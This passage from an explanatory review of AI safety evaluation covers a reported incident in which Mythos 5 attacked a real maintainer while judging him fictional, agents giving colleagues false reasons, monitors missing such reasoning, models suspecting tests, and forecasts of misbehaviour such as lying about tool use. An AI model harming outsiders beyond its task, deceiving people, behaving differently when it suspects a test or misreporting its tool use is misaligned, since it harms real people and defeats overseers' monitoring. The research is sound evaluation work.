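The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and, instead of letting it work, asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that the attack was harmful and against the rules. The summary contained enough information for the right answer, but the model didn't act on it. The question may have drawn the model's attention to harm, which nothing in the task did. That would explain why its answers were better than its behaviour, but it isn't very reassuring, because nobody asks an agent such a question before each step of its work.

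An explicit prohibition worked much better than the 16 added facts, from which the model could have worked out that it should not attack. When the researchers kept those facts and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That failure rate would still be unacceptable in a system with access to real people's software, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

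Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. But the result depends partly on which question the models are asked. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

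### Reasoning towards the finish

Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that it reached the conclusion that let it continue its task rather than the one the evidence supported. They compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the test's designers. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there if the maintainer is a person, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

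In 17% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the target couldn't be an outsider because a responsible hacking test would never allow an attack on one. This is circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the test. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

The case for motivated reasoning rests on two comparisons. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. All the bad arguments were also for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion. Two things weaken the second comparison. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. And a model that has spent hours in a hacking contest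 might lean towards thinking that everything is staged, even if it has no bias towards finishing the job. But a simple mistake about the facts wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 continued in situations where it could state correctly that a real person would suffer.

The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that help a model complete its task, whether or not they are true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

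*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) found a similar pattern in a less dramatic setting, a simulated office where AI agents divided up work after two employees had confided that they would not work with a particular colleague. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but of the 135 agents that acted on this wish, 107 gave their colleagues false or misleading reasons. In their reasoning, agents frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that it wasn't false. Taraz and colleagues point out that such reasoning makes it harder to call the behaviour deception in the strict sense, but doesn't reduce its effects.

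A model's belief that nothing is real can also mislead people who supervise AI agents. Companies use monitoring software that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent, and an agent that has convinced itself its victim is fictional may show none. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed.

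### A hundred simulated challenges

A single incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 varied hacking challenges, each with a stated target. They started every model from a summary of failed attempts to reach the target and recorded how often it tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge. Everything was simulated, with another AI model playing the outside world.

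| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
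| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

Six of the eight models made at least one such attempt, so the incident was not a freak event. Not all of the low rates indicate restraint. When Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped short, they mostly reasoned that going further would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short.

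GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it realized that nobody could get hurt. If so, its 32% attack rate overestimates how often it would attack on the real internet. For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the edited summaries. They argue, however, that the attacks broke the rules of the challenge even if everything was simulated. That is still a failure to follow instructions, but it is less serious than being willing to harm people.

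This explanation is much less convincing for Mythos 5. Its output seldom described tool results as fabricated, and its reasoning more often described services such as code-sharing websites as real than as simulated.

### What is left of the role-play objection

According to the role-play objection, a model that misbehaves in an invented scenario is only continuing a story. This is reassuring only if the model can distinguish stories from real life, which Mythos 5 failed to do in July 2026.

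Evaluators can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that its victim wasn't real. If Mythos 5 sincerely took the maintainer for a fictional character, its belief that nothing was real helped to cause an attack on a real person, so a tendency to see fiction everywhere is itself a danger. But the experiments with edited summaries suggest that it called the maintainer fictional because that allowed the task to continue. In that case it was making an excuse, and a model that makes such excuses in a test may also make them in real use.

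Models also sometimes mistake ordinary work for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of AI agents. Even this low rate can make most claims that a task is simulated false, if real tasks far outnumber tests. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, of which 1,000 are simulated tests. If the agents recognise a quarter of the tests as simulated, they will be right 250 times. If they also call 0.76% of the 999,000 real tasks simulated, they will be wrong about 7,600 times. Roughly 97% of their claims that a task is simulated would be false, even though they are over 30 times as likely to make such a claim in a test as in real work.

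Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sound advice for deciding whether a fault exists, but not for estimating how often the fault will appear in real use.

The incident also answers only part of the role-play objection. Mythos 5 was in a hacking contest, where its task was to attack computers and much of what it encountered really was artificial. Taraz and colleagues note that the largest real-world incidents of 2026 all involved agents that already had an adversarial task. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether a model managing a company's email would treat the staff as fictional.

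### When good behaviour is hard to believe

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 on the 100 challenges. The company may have fixed the problem, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although 45% of its answers identified the purpose at least partly when the researchers asked about it afterwards. After reading transcripts of the edited-summary experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues think greater suspicion may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record there. They can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models suspected nothing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness is responsible.

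The uncertainty has since grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, so the result doesn't prove that it behaved well because it thought it was being tested. But it leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would include only 12 such cases. Even if the model behaved well in all 12, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as 22%.

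Souly and colleagues recorded far less suspicion in an earlier test of models assisting with safety research. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The scenarios differed too much for these figures to show how fast awareness is rising, but Opus is the newer of the two models, so a newer model isn't always more suspicious.

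All these figures come from what models write, so they can miss suspicion that a model doesn't express. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's December study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also notice an implausible email without mentioning it.

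There is some evidence from outside hacking that models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden danger, such as putting away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. In some versions the model only had to say what a robot should do, while in others it controlled a simulated robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when it showed signs of suspecting a test, compared with 39% when it didn't. The difference was in the same direction for the two other models with open weights.

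However, the type of task could explain much of this difference. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of runs where the model gave a single answer and 6% of runs where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2% of the simplest cases when it only had to answer a question, compared with 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. Suspicious runs would therefore look safer even if suspicion had no effect, unless they were compared only with other runs on the same type of task.

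Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution, either. In one run, DeepSeek was about to combine two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas. It noted in its reasoning that this was a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then wrongly decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead.

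## Can simulated conversations forecast how an AI system will behave in use?

Researchers can reuse conversations people have already had instead of inventing scenarios. OpenAI does this with some new models in a procedure it calls *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the procedure. It produces a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, which the company can check once people are using the model.

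### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Researchers randomly sample user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, then have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If the user had asked for the price of a train ticket, for example, GPT-5.4 may invent the result of a search it never made.

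An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each known kind, another model labels the replies using instructions the researchers fixed in advance, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers use the same instructions to label GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and compare the two rates.

This design produces forecasts that can be checked against real use. If the simulation gives 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure is 60, the forecast was too low by a factor of three. The 96% blackmail rate in Anthropic's experiment can't be checked this way, because it doesn't estimate how often anything happens in real use. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem with this design, since GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones (5.1% and 5.4% of the time).

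However, the comparison can't reveal every error. If the labelling model misses half of all invented search results, both rates will be half their true values, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates.

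OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between 60 forecasts and the real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for common and rare behaviours. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5, and the two rates also differed widely for GPT-5.2. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

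Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. For nine kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI also had a conventional test made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to them, so they couldn't indicate a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

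The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The results didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few categories show why (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
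|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, which nobody could have learned from the old rates. But it predicted that calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, would almost disappear. The behaviour instead tripled, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

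Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a method that assumes no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Before release, a company also doesn't know which categories will change, only which ones the simulation predicts will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three.

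The simulation did better in the test of 13 changes partly because the researchers compared the *simulated* rates of both models. Even if the simulation halves every rate, the comparison still shows which model is worse. A company that wants to know whether a new model is an improvement should therefore simulate the old one as well.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour would have found one new behaviour, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But the researchers established this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so this is little evidence of how many other new faults such an audit would catch.

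### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own real conversations. If $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ its rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate, then

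$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{artificial conditions}}$$

Suppose the real rate is 40, and the simulation gives 20 on the model's own conversations and 30 on older ones. The artificial conditions halve the rate, and using older conversations raises it by half. These errors partly cancel out, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low.

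For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the artificial conditions. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Only the next set of forecasts can show how much the fix helped. The factor of 2.5 comes from two fairly similar models, and a model with new abilities could change people's requests much more.

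Outsiders can't repeat these checks because the conversations are private, but they can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

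### Simulated tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to open files, run programs or fetch data. The results depend on the state of other computers at the time. Researchers can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent, Codex.

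To measure realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending half the time. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the tool simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

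A more capable judge might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 did not. The score would also barely change if the simulated tools behaved strangely in one task out of 1,000, even if that was the task in which a model would do something dangerous. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates were similar to those with real tools.

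OpenAI has since applied the method to newer models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, their number could have fallen partly because misbehaviour became harder to detect.

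### Simulated users

Deployment simulation usually covers a single reply, so no one has to play the user. Tests of longer conversations need user responses to the AI's messages, and researchers often have another language model write them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent deals with customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

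Most simulated customers were easier to help than people were. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers often gave their full name, email address and order number straight away, while a person might only ask for help with a return, so the agent had to ask for the rest. The people in the study were also acting as customers, and those who stand to lose their own money may be even less patient.

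Simulated users predict an agent's success less accurately for some groups of people than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on retail tasks with people in four countries. Among Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Changing only the model that played the customer could also shift the agent's success rate by almost nine points, which could easily be more than the difference between two competing agents.

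Simulated users didn't make every task easier, though. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Chance explains some of this, because an agent with a 20% success rate will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

A simulated user can also miss a difference that real users respond to. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Users simulated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

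Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, refuted it. This matters for tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give in when a user disagrees, because Luna would push back mostly when the chatbot was wrong and should give in.

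The size of this problem depends on the simulator and on what counts as pushback. Luna often responded to a challenge by restating its request. Some of these restatements were really insistence, and counting them as pushback would shrink the gap between Luna and real users by a third to a half or more. Two Claude models distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but they pushed back far too often after both.

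Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard ones to see whether the ranking holds. This keeps most of the savings from simulation and can still show that the simulated ranking is wrong.

### Tests inside real software

Ordinary conversations contain few opportunities for sabotage or theft, so researchers still have to invent some situations, but they can place the model in software that people really use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario for another. They ran the tested model inside coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex, so its standing instructions and tool descriptions were genuine.

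They then showed the tested model a transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. When the test used the real software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 21% of the time, up from 9%. The gain was much smaller for GPT-5.5 (from 0.1% to 3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (from 2% to 3%). They also had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the scenario and pick the most realistic version before the test continued. Combining this with the real software raised GPT-5.5's figure to 9%, still far below the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

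Part of the problem is the task itself, since few programmers ask an agent to sabotage a competitor. Souly and colleagues had earlier simulated ordinary programming tasks in an imitation of Claude Code. Even the best model distinguished these from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as simulated. Newer models may be better at detecting simulations even of ordinary tasks. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real programming sessions using either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the re-creation for the real session less than 20% of the time.

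Making the scenarios more realistic also showed that artificial tests can exaggerate some faults and hide others. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic scenarios. Much of its worst behaviour in the original tests was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. That behaviour depended on a contrived combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic scenarios. It refused when the harm was stated openly, as in the original tests, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work.

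### Failures too rare to appear

A sample of real conversations, however faithful, will miss most very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the probability that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

Researchers should therefore expect to find no examples of the failure in their sample, whether or not it exists. They would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

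The same reasoning shows what a clean sample rules out. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $N$ conversations is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

so after 1 million conversations without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, as many as 3,000 of them could still contain the failure. The bound also assumes that the labelling model catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/N$.

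OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of have to be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind once it had appeared ten times, so with about 700,000 conversations they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

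Researchers can find rare failures with a smaller sample if they know which kinds of conversation to sample more heavily. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always in the 1% that involve moving money. Within that 1%, the rate is 1 in 100,000, so a sample of a million such conversations would contain about ten failures. Researchers can then divide the rate by 100 to estimate how common the failure is overall, much as survey researchers correct for interviewing too many pensioners. But this won't reveal a failure in conversations that nobody thought to sample more heavily, or one that depends on an ability the previous model didn't have.

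### Average rates and worst cases

The overall rate of misbehaviour is an average over everything people might write to a model:

$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs in real use, and $m(x)$ is how often the model misbehaves in response. Deployment simulation estimates $R$ by drawing inputs roughly as often as they occur in real use. A stress test measures $m(x)$ for one or a few chosen inputs.

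A forecast of how an AI system will behave in use can't be inferred from a stress test, or the reverse. A reassuring forecast and an alarming stress test can both be correct if the input in the stress test is rare enough in use.

A stress test doesn't forecast how often a model will misbehave in use, even if its scenarios are realistic. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 invented scenarios to see, for example, whether they would lie under pressure or resist being shut down. People rated a sample of the scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 90% of the scenarios, but that doesn't mean it misbehaves in one conversation out of ten. The pass rate depends on the mix of scenarios, which included 239 about manipulating users but only 75 about resisting attacks.

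Attackers can also make a rare input common. A thief who finds an email that gets an agent to send money can reuse that email as often as they like, so a forecast based on earlier conversations could greatly underestimate how often the agent will fail.
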